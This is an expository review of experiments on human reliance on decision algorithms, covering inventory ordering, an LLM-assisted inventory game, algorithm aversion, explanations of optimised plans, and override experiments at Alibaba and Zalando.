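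The finding counts against a stable dislike of mismatches between orders and demand as the main cause, since people with that preference should keep ordering near the middle of the demand range however much they practise. Anchoring and misleading feedback both fit the finding better.

A company can also avoid the problem by having managers forecast demand and software convert the forecast into an order, since the conversion is only arithmetic. Schweitzer and Cachon, who suggested this, warned that managers might resent losing control or distort their forecasts to get the order they wanted.

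### Splitting the difference with an algorithm

Software can also make the forecast, leaving the manager to decide whether to change it. The best decision depends on whether the manager has information the software lacks.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong suspected that people ignore this difference. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2026), they describe "naïve advice weighting", in which a person takes a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with the same weight every time. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 coats, a planner guesses 140, and the planner settles on 120. If the planner's guess is higher because they know about a promotion that will sell 40 extra coats and isn't in the algorithm's data, the right answer is 140. If there is no promotion and the planner is simply worse at forecasting, the right answer is 100. The planner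 is off by 20 coats in both cases, because they trust the algorithm too much when there is a promotion and too little when there isn't.

In their first experiment, which was online, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's prediction for each. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. This differs from algorithm aversion because the same person can rely on the algorithm too much for one product and too little for the next.

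In a second experiment, the researchers told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced prediction error by 25%, because people could better judge when to depart from its predictions. A planner who knows whether the algorithm's data include promotions can adjust the forecast if they don't, and avoid counting the promotion twice if they do. In a third experiment, the researchers discouraged averaging and had people use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%. The coat planner would start at 100 and add 40 only if a promotion was missing from the algorithm's data.

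Ibrahim, Kim and Tong had reached a similar remedy in a different way in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021). They compared asking people for a forecast with asking them only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for their private information. To make a full forecast, people must work through data the algorithm already has, and they do this inconsistently. Suppose a planner's reading of the public data is typically off by 20 coats and their estimate of the promotion's effect by 10. If the two errors are independent, a full forecast will typically be off by about 22 coats, but an adjustment to an accurate algorithm's forecast will be off by only 10. The advantage shrinks if people are also erratic about their private information, and it disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

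People with no private information may still have reason to depart from an algorithm, because its predictions may be poor for cases unlike those in its training data. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested two interventions for this situation, which together brought people's predictions 49% closer to the best available ones.

These results suggest that people average a recommendation with their own judgement, at least when they predict a quantity. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume instead that people either follow a recommendation or ignore it. Averaging isn't possible in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to perform a biopsy.

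### A classroom game with three kinds of advice

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, used a task closer to a planner's job. Players manage one product for many weeks. They earn a fixed margin on each sale and pay a holding cost for each unit left at the end of a week. Unsold units carry over to the next week, but sales are lost when stock runs out. Deliveries may take time, and some never arrive.

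Even with one product, the best policy for such a game is very hard to calculate, so the researchers instead scored each player as their profit divided by what they would earn if they served every customer and never had anything left over. Nobody could expect to reach 1, and a loss counts as 0.

One source of advice was a standard inventory formula, which sets a target stock level using the average and variability of demand estimated from all past weeks. Suppose demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 25, delivery is immediate, the margin is 4 and the holding cost is 1. The critical fractile is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, and the target that covers demand in 80% of weeks is about 121. A shop with 50 units on hand should order 71. A cap prevents very large orders. The formula gives old weeks as much weight as recent ones, relies on the promised delivery time, and counts lost shipments as though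 they were still on the way.

The other source was a large language model (LLM). The researchers gave it the formula's recommendation and known weaknesses, along with a product description and the date, and let it override the formula. They first tested the systems without people on 1,320 cases, 600 of them built from sales data from the clothing company H&M. With Gemini 3 Flash as the LLM, the formula alone scored 0.445, the LLM alone 0.494, and the LLM with the formula's advice 0.538.

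The LLM helped most when something had gone wrong that the formula couldn't detect. In one case the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as in stock or on their way. The LLM worked out that three shipments had been lost and ordered 210 units. But it also mistook random variation for real patterns. In a case where demand averaged about 100 throughout, it interpreted one week of 145 as a shift to a higher level. Demand over the next five weeks was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

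The LLM also responded weakly to costs, as the newsvendor students did. When the critical fractile rose from 50% to 95%, the share of weeks with stock left over rose from 74% to 76% for the LLM working alone and from 47% to 60% for the formula. Neither could match the fractile exactly because of delivery delays.

For the experiment with people, 69 participants in a class played up to three games each, under three different arrangements:

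- In Mode A, the person saw the formula's recommendation and decided.
- In Mode B, the person saw the recommendations of both the formula and the LLM, read the LLM's reasons, and decided.
- In Mode C, the LLM decided, and the person could give it written guidance every four weeks.

The products were a swimsuit with immediate delivery, a blazer that took a week to arrive, and trousers for which a quarter of orders never came. The researchers randomly matched arrangements to products so that each player would get every arrangement and every product once. Some players ran out of time, so only 187 of a possible 207 games were completed. Participation was voluntary and anonymous and did not affect grades. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

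| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| LLM, with a person's guidance (Mode C) | 0.464 |
| Person, with the formula's advice (Mode A) | 0.466 |
| LLM alone, with the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| Person, with advice from both (Mode B) | 0.534 |

After adjusting for differences between players and products, Mode B beat Mode A by 0.068 and Mode C by 0.072, and both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance. People with the formula's advice did better than the formula, and people with both kinds of advice did better than the LLM. The LLM scored slightly lower with human guidance than without it. Baek and colleagues report no test of that small difference, but occasional guidance clearly didn't work as well as letting people decide. They caution that stronger models, or better ways to pass on guidance, could narrow or reverse the gap between Modes B and C.

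Players overrode the LLM for recognisable reasons, such as a sudden jump in demand. They ordered fewer blazers than it recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. They also ordered more trousers than it recommended late in the game, when it had often failed to detect missing shipments. Because the score depends on what customers actually bought, an override could score higher than both recommendations.

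The formula was a weak benchmark, however, because it had no way to detect lost shipments, and a quarter of shipments were lost for one of the three products. Many companies could fix that without people or an LLM by writing off overdue orders. The statistical tests allow for differences between players, but there were only three products, so the size of the gains might be quite different with other products.

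### What the complementarity measure can establish

Baek and colleagues also measured complementarity, which at the group level is the average score of people working with the LLM minus the average score of people alone or the LLM alone, whichever is higher. Averaged over the three products, people with the LLM scored 0.534 and the better of the other two scored 0.484, so complementarity was 0.050, or about 10%.

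A group can show such a gain even if no individual does. Suppose the LLM would score 0.50 alone, a weak player 0.40 and a strong player 0.60. If the weak player copies the LLM and the strong player ignores it, they score 0.50 and 0.60. Their average is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the LLM alone and 0.50 for the two players without it. But neither player has beaten both the LLM and their own unaided score.

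A person benefits from collaborating if they score higher with the LLM than both they and the LLM would score alone. Researchers can't observe this directly, because each person played each product only once, but Baek and colleagues prove that comparing different groups still gives a minimum for the share of people who benefit. Suppose 80% of people would score 0.5 or less even if each could choose the better of playing alone and letting the LLM play. If only 30% score 0.5 or less when they collaborate, at least 50% must score above 0.5 only because they collaborated. The researchers look for the score at which the gap between these two percentages is largest.

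| Product | Minimum share of people who gained | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Swimsuit | 60.5% | 0.048 |
| Blazer | 30.2% | −0.012 |
| Trousers | 35.9% | 0.022 |

The minimum share of people who gained does not show how many lost. For the blazer, the average gain was slightly negative even though at least 30% of people gained, so others must have done worse than they could have by playing alone or leaving it to the LLM. Only the swimsuit's average was clearly different from zero. Across the products, the average gain per person was about 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the group. People who always knew whether to trust themselves or the LLM could therefore have produced more than half of the group's gain without real collaboration.

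The minimums are also less reliable than they look. Each is based on about 20 people per arrangement and product, and choosing the score with the largest gap also picks up chance differences, so even two small groups with identical abilities would usually show some gap. Baek and colleagues' confidence intervals exclude zero for all three products, but this is weak reassurance because the estimate cannot be negative.

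"People without the LLM" also refers to Mode A players, who already had the formula's recommendation, so the experiment measures what an LLM adds to conventional decision support. No group played without advice, so the experiment cannot show how much the formula helped people or whether it made some of them perform worse. It also cannot separate the effect of the LLM's recommendation from that of its written reasons, because Mode B players saw both.

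### Students and professional planners

Davis and Flicker cite an experiment by Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann (2012) in which purchasing managers showed the pull to centre, as did first-year undergraduates and graduate students. Schweitzer and Cachon also describe work by Fisher and Raman (1996) with a fashion manufacturer, whose managers consistently ordered less than an algorithm recommended. The algorithm would have raised profits by about 60%. The pull to centre predicts low orders for fashion, which usually has high margins, but a dislike of risk predicts them equally well. An experiment can separate the two explanations by giving the same people a low-margin product and checking whether they order too much, as the pull to centre predicts.

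The stakes in these games are very small. Schweitzer and Cachon paid one randomly chosen student, converting earnings at 300 francs to the dollar. A student who placed the average orders instead of the best ones gave up about $5.80 if chosen, or an expected 17 cents given the 1-in-34 chance. A planner's bonus and reputation may depend on the outcome. McLaughlin and Spiess's theory centres on the extra penalty for being wrong after departing from a recommendation, and an anonymous game has almost no such penalty. People might take more care at work, or they might follow bad advice to protect themselves.

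Planners also receive worse feedback than students. The players in Schweitzer and Cachon's game and in Baek and colleagues' game saw the full demand even when they ran out of stock, whereas a shop that sells out often can't tell how much more it would have sold. A fashion buyer gets one result per season, and next season's styles and customers will be different. Years in the job therefore don't provide the rapid experience that weakened the pull towards average demand in the laboratory, though a company could provide it with a simulator.

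Experimenters also decide how much private information participants have, which limits what they can say about whether a company should allow overrides. The coat planner who always splits the difference misses by 20 coats with or without a promotion. If the company banned overrides, it would miss by 40 coats with a promotion and by none without one, so the ban would reduce the average miss if promotions affected fewer than half of the products. An experiment can show that planners tend to split the difference, but only a company's own records, such as those of store managers' orders, can show how often its employees know something the algorithm doesn't.

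## Laboratory experiments on errors, control and explanation

The coat planner who settles halfway between their own figure and an algorithm's is still using the algorithm, but some people stop using one, often after seeing it make mistakes. Experimenters have studied when this happens, and whether people rely on an algorithm more sensibly if they can change its output or read an explanation of it.

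### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play a business school admissions officer. For each of a series of real past students, participants saw eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

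The experiment had two stages. In the first, which covered forecasts for 15 students, some participants saw how their own forecasts compared with the actual results, some saw how the model's compared, some saw both, and a control group skipped the stage. In the second, everyone could earn $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within five percentiles of the actual result. They had to choose in advance whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten.

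The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 instead of $1.38. But participants who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Seeing their own mistakes did not discourage them from using their own forecasts in the same way.

Two further studies instead had participants rank US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which the model's errors were about half as large as people's. In another study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, rather than their own. The last column of the table gives the difference in how often people chose the model between those who had seen both forecasters perform and those who had never seen the model perform. Each figure is the largest difference consistent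 with the published test statistics.

| Task | People | Average error: model | Average error: human | Fall in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, against own forecasts | 361 | 22.1 | 26.6 | up to 41 points |
| Airlines, against own forecasts | 410 | 4.5 | 8.9 | up to 13 points |
| Airlines, repeated | 1,036 | 4.3 | 8.3 | up to 16 points |
| Students, against a stranger's forecasts | 354 | 22.0 | 26.6 | up to 24 points |

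The effect is consistent in direction but varies a lot in size, and it is smallest where the model's advantage is largest. In the first airline study, the difference is no longer statistically significant if the analysis includes only people who saw the model beat them. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large repeat because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

Seeing the model make errors reduced people's confidence in it and made their beliefs about it more accurate. In the first study, the control group expected the model to come within five percentiles 47% of the time, while people who had seen only the model's results expected 28%. The true figure was about 18%. The main mistake of those who had seen the model's results was overestimating their own accuracy. They expected to come that close 33% of the time, but people actually managed about 14%.

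Overconfidence is only part of the explanation. People who had seen both sets of results rated the model slightly above themselves, at 37% against 32%, and most people who said they were equally confident in both still bet on the human. Participants in the later studies thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may reasonably forgive a person's error sooner than a model's, although participants got no feedback to learn from in the second stage.

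### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. Everyone saw the same advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. They moved their estimates about 45% of the way towards the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm and 30% when it was attributed to people.

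The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and her co-authors did not show participants the algorithm's past errors. Dietvorst and colleagues' control group, who hadn't seen any errors either, also had more confidence in the model than in themselves. Logg's participants preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's, but the preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. It was also weaker among people who made forecasts for a living, and their accuracy suffered.

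Experiments could reach conflicting conclusions because they measure reliance differently, even if everyone behaved identically. Suppose a person's own estimate is 140, the algorithm's is 100, and the person wants to give the algorithm a weight of 45%. If they can revise their estimate, they move to 122, and a researcher who sees them move less for human advice calls this algorithm appreciation. If they must choose one of the two forecasts, they choose 140, which is closer to 122, and the researcher calls this algorithm aversion. A weight of 45% may also be too low if the algorithm is much more accurate than the person.

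*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies by Qin, Zhou and colleagues, found both aversion and appreciation. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. Otherwise they tended to prefer a human. This suggests that people would accept software more readily for stock levels and delivery routes than for staff rosters, where employees may want someone to consider their circumstances.

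### What carries over from forecasts to plans

All these tasks are estimates or forecasts, which people can compare with the true values. An optimised plan is harder to check. A printer manager who sells everything learns that the plan worked, but not whether another plan would have earned more. People will therefore miss many errors in optimised plans, including serious ones, that would discourage them from using a forecasting model.

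Decision-makers may also see errors that aren't there. In Schweitzer and Cachon's game, when each unit costs 3 francs, the best order leaves unsold stock in 75% of rounds and exactly matches demand in only one round in 300. A manager who compares each order with that day's demand will almost always think it was wrong, even though no other order does better on average. Visible errors therefore probably matter most for plans that depend on an uncertain future, and less for something like a delivery route with fixed addresses, where the user's difficulty is telling a good route from a mediocre one.

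### Letting people adjust the output

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts slightly may make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a set of three studies with paid forecasts. Participants again chose between their own forecasts and a model's. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each one by up to ten percentiles. Limiting the adjustment to two percentiles made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control but didn't need much.

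The adjustments usually made the model's forecasts worse, but the people who could make them still did better overall, because fewer of them fell back on their own forecasts. A tight limit restricts the harm adjustments can do, since moving a forecast by two percentiles can add at most two to its error. In the 2015 student task, the average error was 22.1 for the model and 26.6 for people. At those error rates, if a third of people use the model unchanged and the rest use their own forecasts, the average error is 25.1. If three-quarters use the model and every adjustment goes two percentiles in the wrong direction, the average error is still lower, at 24.7. With a limit of ten percentiles, the worst case is 30.7, so allowing adjustments could increase the average error, although real adjustments would not all be wrong.

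The same compromise works for some optimisation problems. In Schweitzer and Cachon's game, letting people change the best order of 225 by up to ten units would reduce the average profit of 1,017 francs by at most about 2 francs, because profit changes little near the best order. The compromise works less well when the constraints are tight. One swap in the printer factory costs $130, and moving a single customer to another delivery round can make the driver late for every later customer on that round.

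Asking people to correct a system may have the opposite effect from letting them adjust its output. In the three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), participants who gave a system feedback on questions with an objectively correct answer came to trust it less and think it less accurate, even when their feedback improved it. This did not happen when the feedback was a matter of opinion. One possible reason is that people looking for errors notice more of them.

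### Delegating prices to an algorithm

Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested control in a setting where the outcome also depends on a competitor. Participants played in pairs, each running a firm that sold the same product to 60 simulated customers, who bought from the cheaper firm if its price was 4 or less. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 per round. If one charged 3 instead, it earned 180 that round and the other earned nothing. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing.

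The algorithm had learned its strategy in simulations. It starts by charging 4 and charges 4 again if both firms have just done so. After almost any other result it charges 1 as a punishment, and it returns to 4 once both firms have charged 1. A firm that undercuts the algorithm earns 180 and then 30, less than the 240 it would have earned over the same two rounds by charging 4.

Of the 300 participants, 100 set their own prices, 100 could hand all their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game, and 100 could receive its recommendations and override them. Each person played five games. On average, participants who could hand over their pricing did so in 53% of cases, and those who could receive recommendations opted to in 82%. Both rates fell over the five games.

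The second figure says little about reliance, because recommendations cost nothing and committed nobody. Participants who received them often overrode them:

- When the algorithm recommended 4, they chose a different price 21% to 50% of the time, depending on the game. The average departure was downwards, by 2.2.
- When it recommended 1, they chose a higher price 32% to 43% of the time. The average departure was upwards, by 1.7.

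Overriding the low recommendations was also costly, because the algorithm kept recommending a price of 1 until both firms had charged it. This phase should have lasted about one round, but it averaged 1.9 rounds and once lasted 21. By the fifth game, the average market price was 3.1 for people without an algorithm, 2.7 for those who could delegate to one and 2.2 for those who received recommendations. When both firms had opted for recommendations, each earned about 69 per round across the five games, although following them would have guaranteed 120. Customers benefited from the lower prices.

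Normann and colleagues suggest that people accepted the algorithm in principle but lost faith in particular recommendations that looked unprofitable, for example after a competitor had undercut them. They compare this with a forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in which one visible error reduced reliance on an algorithm's advice but a similar error by a human adviser had little effect. A simpler explanation for some of the overrides is that a firm charging 4 earns nothing if its rival charges less, so a participant who expected the rival to override had good reason to override too.

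Some participants also wanted something other than profit. In about a third of the markets where only one firm had delegated its prices, the other firm repeatedly undercut the algorithm, although cooperating with it would have earned more. Participants had played practice rounds against the algorithm and seen figures on its past performance, so Normann and colleagues conclude that these people cared more about beating their opponent than about the money, a preference that better information about the algorithm wouldn't change.

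### Testing a solver by changing its answer

Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, studied optimisation directly. Their software assigned customers to electricians and ordered the visits to minimise total distance while meeting each customer's time window. Participants rated the solutions and their trust in several "solvers", the programs that find the solutions. The researchers simulated the solvers. The good one showed the best routes they had found, and the poor one showed routes 30% longer.

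In the first study, 28 people rated each solver with and without feedback on its progress. The feedback was an animation of the successive solutions, with a line chart of the falling distance. It raised trust in the poor solver but had no statistically significant effect on trust in the good one. Without feedback, 5 of the 28 trusted the poor solver more than the good one. With feedback on both, 13 did, and the group as a whole rated the two almost equally. The 14 participants with some knowledge of optimisation or routing were also misled.

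The chart's design explains this. The program added a point only when it found a shorter route, so the line could only go down. The researchers had also scaled the charts to make the slopes look similar for both solvers, because people in a pilot had judged quality by the slope. A falling line shows that the final route is shorter than the first, but not how close it is to the shortest possible. One participant took the falling line as evidence that the solver was "doing its work properly".

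The second study had 30 participants and added a medium solver, with routes 15% longer than the good one's. Ten people could only look at the routes. Ten could drag customers to another electrician or another place in the order and see how the distance changed. The last ten could also press a button that put one electrician's visits in the best order. On average, all three groups could tell the poor solver from the good one, but only the people who could change the routes could reliably tell the medium one from the good one. Five of the ten who could only look trusted the medium solver more than the good one, compared with none of the ten who had the button.

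People with the button trusted the good solver more, and the medium one less, than people who could only look at the routes. They had usually tried to improve the routes and drawn the right conclusion about the solver. Those who dragged customers by hand never improved the good solver's solutions, but improved an average of 2.4 of the medium solver's six solutions and 3.6 of the poor solver's. The gains from the button were too inconsistent, and the groups too small, to tell how much it added to dragging alone.

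Making small changes to a plan only compares it with similar plans. The workshop owner's cheapest plan, for example, is to skip the Monday order and send the van. Skipping the order alone earns nothing, and sending the van alone adds the cost of a needless trip, so an owner who tests one change at a time will conclude that the usual order is best. The experiment also measured ratings rather than decisions, so it doesn't show that people with the button would have carried out more good routes and fewer bad ones.

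### Explaining a recommendation

An explanation can raise people's trust, improve their understanding or help them decide better, and it can do any one of these without the others. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, measured all three, using self-reports for trust and understanding. In their online study, "Eggsbert", 213 participants had to adjust up to five settings of an imaginary machine, such as the egg's mass and starting temperature, to make a perfect soft-boiled egg, with five attempts at each egg.

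Participants started from settings recommended by Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by trying some, modelling the results and choosing what to try next. The researchers had made some of the recommended values slightly wrong. Each participant cooked three eggs with the recommendation alone, then three more with an explanation added. A third saw the explanation as a bar chart, a third as rules and a third as text.

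| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 29% | 54% |
| "I understood the recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| "I understood how the machine works" (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Total score on a trust questionnaire | 58.6 | 61.2 |

The improvement in decisions is large, but some of it may come from practice, since the eggs without an explanation always came first. The explanations also identified which settings to leave alone and, in the rules and the text, gave a narrow range for each of the others. Participants could do better by following this advice without understanding why it worked. As Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge, people may also have reported more understanding and trust simply because they were succeeding.

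The three formats produced similar results on every measure. With 71 people per format, however, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more in the success rate, so smaller differences may exist.

Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, studied the length of explanations for meeting schedules. Their software answers questions such as "why is this meeting in the afternoon and not at noon?" by comparing the costs of the two. It can often leave some costs out. If the chosen time costs 2 in total, and the alternative costs 3 for one attendee alone, the explanation can omit the alternative's costs for the other attendees.

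The study analysed answers from 127 of the 130 people recruited. Each participant saw a short and a longer explanation of the same schedule. The short one cited two people's preferences. It was easier to understand for 64% of participants when the longer one cited three people's preferences, and for 81% when the longer one cited four. Similar shares said they would give the short one to somebody else. The study recorded these preferences but did not test whether the short explanation improved people's understanding of the schedule or their decisions about it. Readers of the short explanation may also miss a drawback that matters to them.

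### Good plans and bad plans

An explanation does not help people tell good recommendations from bad ones if it only makes them accept both more often. Suppose half of a system's plans are good, and people accept 70% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. They make the right decision 60% of the time. If explanations raise these acceptance rates to 90% and 70%, people still make the right decision 60% of the time. An explanation has to widen the gap between the two rates to improve decisions.

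Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring this in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms, two from each planner. One planner was a conventional program that was always right. The others used a large language model, and the researchers set them to be right half the time.

| Planner | Correct judgements | Trust after the session (1 to 7) |
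|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 88% | 6.3 |
| Language model | 76% | 3.9 |
| Language model, with explanations | 88% | not significantly different |
| Language model, with a chance to revise the plan | 69% | 4.5 |

Explanations improved people's judgements without raising their trust, which is desirable when the planner is wrong half the time. But each explanation included whether the plan was correct, and participants read it before making their judgement. Those who saw the plain language model's plans judged them without first being told whether they were correct. The experiment therefore shows that people mostly accept a correct verdict when given one, but a company whose software could supply that verdict would not need people to judge the plan.

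Of the three language-model arrangements, the one that let people choose where the model should start revising its plan produced the highest trust and the worst judgements. Neither difference from the plain version was statistically significant, but the pairing of high trust with poor judgement resembles the result for the poor solver with the falling line. In both cases people saw the system do more work, but its answers were no better.

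Truthful explanations can also support a plan that isn't the best. In simulations without human participants, Rachmut and colleagues applied their software to schedules that no single change could improve, but that were not necessarily optimal. Whenever a question concerned one meeting or a randomly chosen alternative, the software could correctly answer that the alternative was no better. When a question proposed the best alternative for several meetings at once, it could still do so about four times in five. A person may conclude from one such answer that the schedule is the best available, although the answer shows only that one alternative is no better.

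A fairer test would give people the same kind of explanation for good and bad plans, without saying which plans are good, and record how often they carried out each. Of these experiments, only Liu and colleagues' routing studies compared good and bad solutions and let people judge for themselves which were good. In those studies, being able to change a solution helped more than seeing how the solver had reached it.

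## Field experiments on overriding the algorithm

A company deciding whether to allow overrides can't rely on its records alone, because employees choose which recommendations to override.

Suppose software sets the price of every coat a shop sells, and managers cut the prices of the styles they expect to do badly. Each of these styles earns €14,000 a month with the cut and would have earned €10,000 without it, while each of the other styles earns €30,000. Comparing the two groups makes the cuts look harmful, although each one added €4,000. If the shop applies only a random half of the cuts, it can compare €14,000 with €10,000, because the two halves otherwise differ only by chance.

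This kind of experiment measures the value of overriding. A company can also randomly vary the recommendations while leaving everyone free to override them, to test whether different advice would work better. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, did this in its warehouses.

### Packing boxes at Alibaba

Alibaba's warehouse workers receive software-generated instructions on which box to use for an order, which items to put in it and in what sequence. The instructions are designed to waste as little space in the box as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from them for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing.

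They distinguished two causes of overrides. In an information override, the worker uses private information to find a better packing. For example, a worker might see that a jumper will squash into a smaller box than its recorded dimensions suggest. In a complexity override, the worker can't follow the instructions exactly or prefers not to. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) gives the examples of orders with many or unusually shaped items. Better data about the items would prevent some information overrides, but wouldn't help a worker who has the right measurements and still can't make everything fit.

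The researchers' new algorithm uses machine learning to predict which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box, and prescribes a larger box for these "targeted" packages from the start.

Prescribing the larger box uses more cardboard, so it is worthwhile only when a switch is likely enough. Suppose the larger box costs 2 cents more, and a worker who tries the small box first and then switches wastes 6 cents' worth of time. Prescribing the small box then costs an extra 8 cents whenever the worker switches, while prescribing the large one always costs an extra 2. The large box is therefore the better recommendation if the chance of a switch is above 25%. At the overall override rate of 5.8%, prescribing it for every package would cost more than it saved, so the algorithm has to identify the difficult packages. In the partial-adherence model of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, single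 decisions like these need no such adjustment, but that model includes no cost for trying and failing to follow a recommendation.

For two weeks in 2018, Alibaba randomly assigned each order to the old algorithm or the new one. The experiment covered 782,360 packages packed by 757 workers. Among targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced average packing time by 4.5% and lowered the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%.

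The reduction in packing time is more informative than the rise in adherence, because adherence can rise without workers becoming more willing to follow the software. A worker who would have fetched a larger box counts as following the instructions once the software prescribes that box, even if the package ends up the same. The time saving is real but applies only to a minority of packages. If the override rate during the test was also about 5.8% of all packages, at most about a fifth of packages can have been targeted, and the saving is around 1% of total packing time unless those packages take much longer than the rest.

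Northwestern University's page for the article gives slightly different figures for the same test. It reports that the workers' "deviation probability" fell from 30.1% to 24.5%, while the published abstract reports that the rate of switching to larger boxes for targeted packages fell from 29.5% to 23.8%. The Northwestern figures must also refer to targeted packages, since workers deviated far less often overall. They are probably higher because they include other kinds of deviation, although the page doesn't define the term. The published figures, which already appeared in a 2020 working paper, are safer to quote. The fall is nearly the same in both versions, at 5.7 percentage points in the abstract and 5.6 on the Northwestern page.

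Workers in both groups could switch boxes whenever they liked, so the experiment did not test whether Alibaba should allow overrides. It also did not separate good overrides from bad ones, and an algorithm trained to predict workers' switches will learn the unnecessary ones along with the sensible ones. The shorter packing times suggest that the sensible switches mattered more, but an algorithm that copied every habit could prescribe a large box for an order that a careful packer would fit in a small one.

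### Blocking price cuts at Zalando

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, has tested overrides of its pricing algorithm. Each week the algorithm forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels. It then picks the discount with the highest expected profit, subject to a revenue target and guardrails, such as a limit on how far a price can move in a week.

Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, see the result and can override it. They can only lower a price, and they set the same discount for a product in every country. Pricing managers then approve the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only that the overall level of discount is acceptable. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that overrides accounted for about 7% of prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit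 in the period studied.

The researchers had reasons to expect either result. Category managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it shows up in the sales data. But a single discount for every country ignores differences in demand, and in interviews some managers said they distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked.

The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, the researchers ranked the managers' proposed overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's, and included only the worse half. For 15 days, Zalando blocked a random selection of these overrides and let the rest through. The managers didn't know about the experiment, so they couldn't change their behaviour because of it. The researchers randomised groups of similar products rather than single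 products, because shoppers who see one coat at full price may buy a similar discounted coat instead, which would exaggerate the difference between the two.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and lasted 13 days. This time Zalando blocked all overrides in a random part of the range, whatever their predicted quality. The table shows the effect of blocking on products that would otherwise have had an override. Price changes are converted to percentages from the logarithms Huelden and colleagues used.

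| Overrides blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worse half | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: worse half | +15% | −27% | −21% | +10% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: better half | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% |
| Second experiment: all | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |

Profit can rise while sales fall sharply if the discount had removed nearly all the margin. Suppose a coat costs the company €48, including delivery and returns. At the manager's price of €50, the company sells 100 coats and makes a profit of €200. At the algorithm's price of €68, it sells 35 and makes €700.

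However, the size of the change is hard to judge from the 237% figure. Under the managers' prices, one half of the products in the first experiment would have made a loss and the other half a profit. The loss and profit partly cancel out, so any change looks large as a percentage of the net result.

The first experiment included only overrides that Zalando's own forecasts had already predicted to be poor, so it does not show that the company's managers make prices worse in general. In the second experiment, blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit on those products by about a third. Across the whole range, including the roughly 93% of cases with no override, profit was 3.6% lower when all overrides were blocked, but this difference was not statistically significant.

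The first result may not hold at other times, even for the worse half of overrides. The second experiment defined the worse half the same way but found a gain of only 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9% to 30%. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, which can explain why the gain is uncertain but not why it is so much smaller. A likelier reason is that the overrides were more drastic in the first experiment, where managers' prices were about 26% below the algorithm's, compared with 13% in the second. Together, the experiments support blocking deep price cuts that the forecast rates badly, but the evidence on mild cuts is much less clear.

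Either way, the ranking contained useful information about which overrides to trust. It comes from the same forecasts as the algorithm's prices, so it can rate an override above the algorithm's choice only because Zalando's managers aren't bound by the algorithm's constraints. For example, if a sandal is selling slowly in August, the algorithm may forecast that half price would earn the most but be unable to cut the price that far in one week, whereas a manager can do so immediately.

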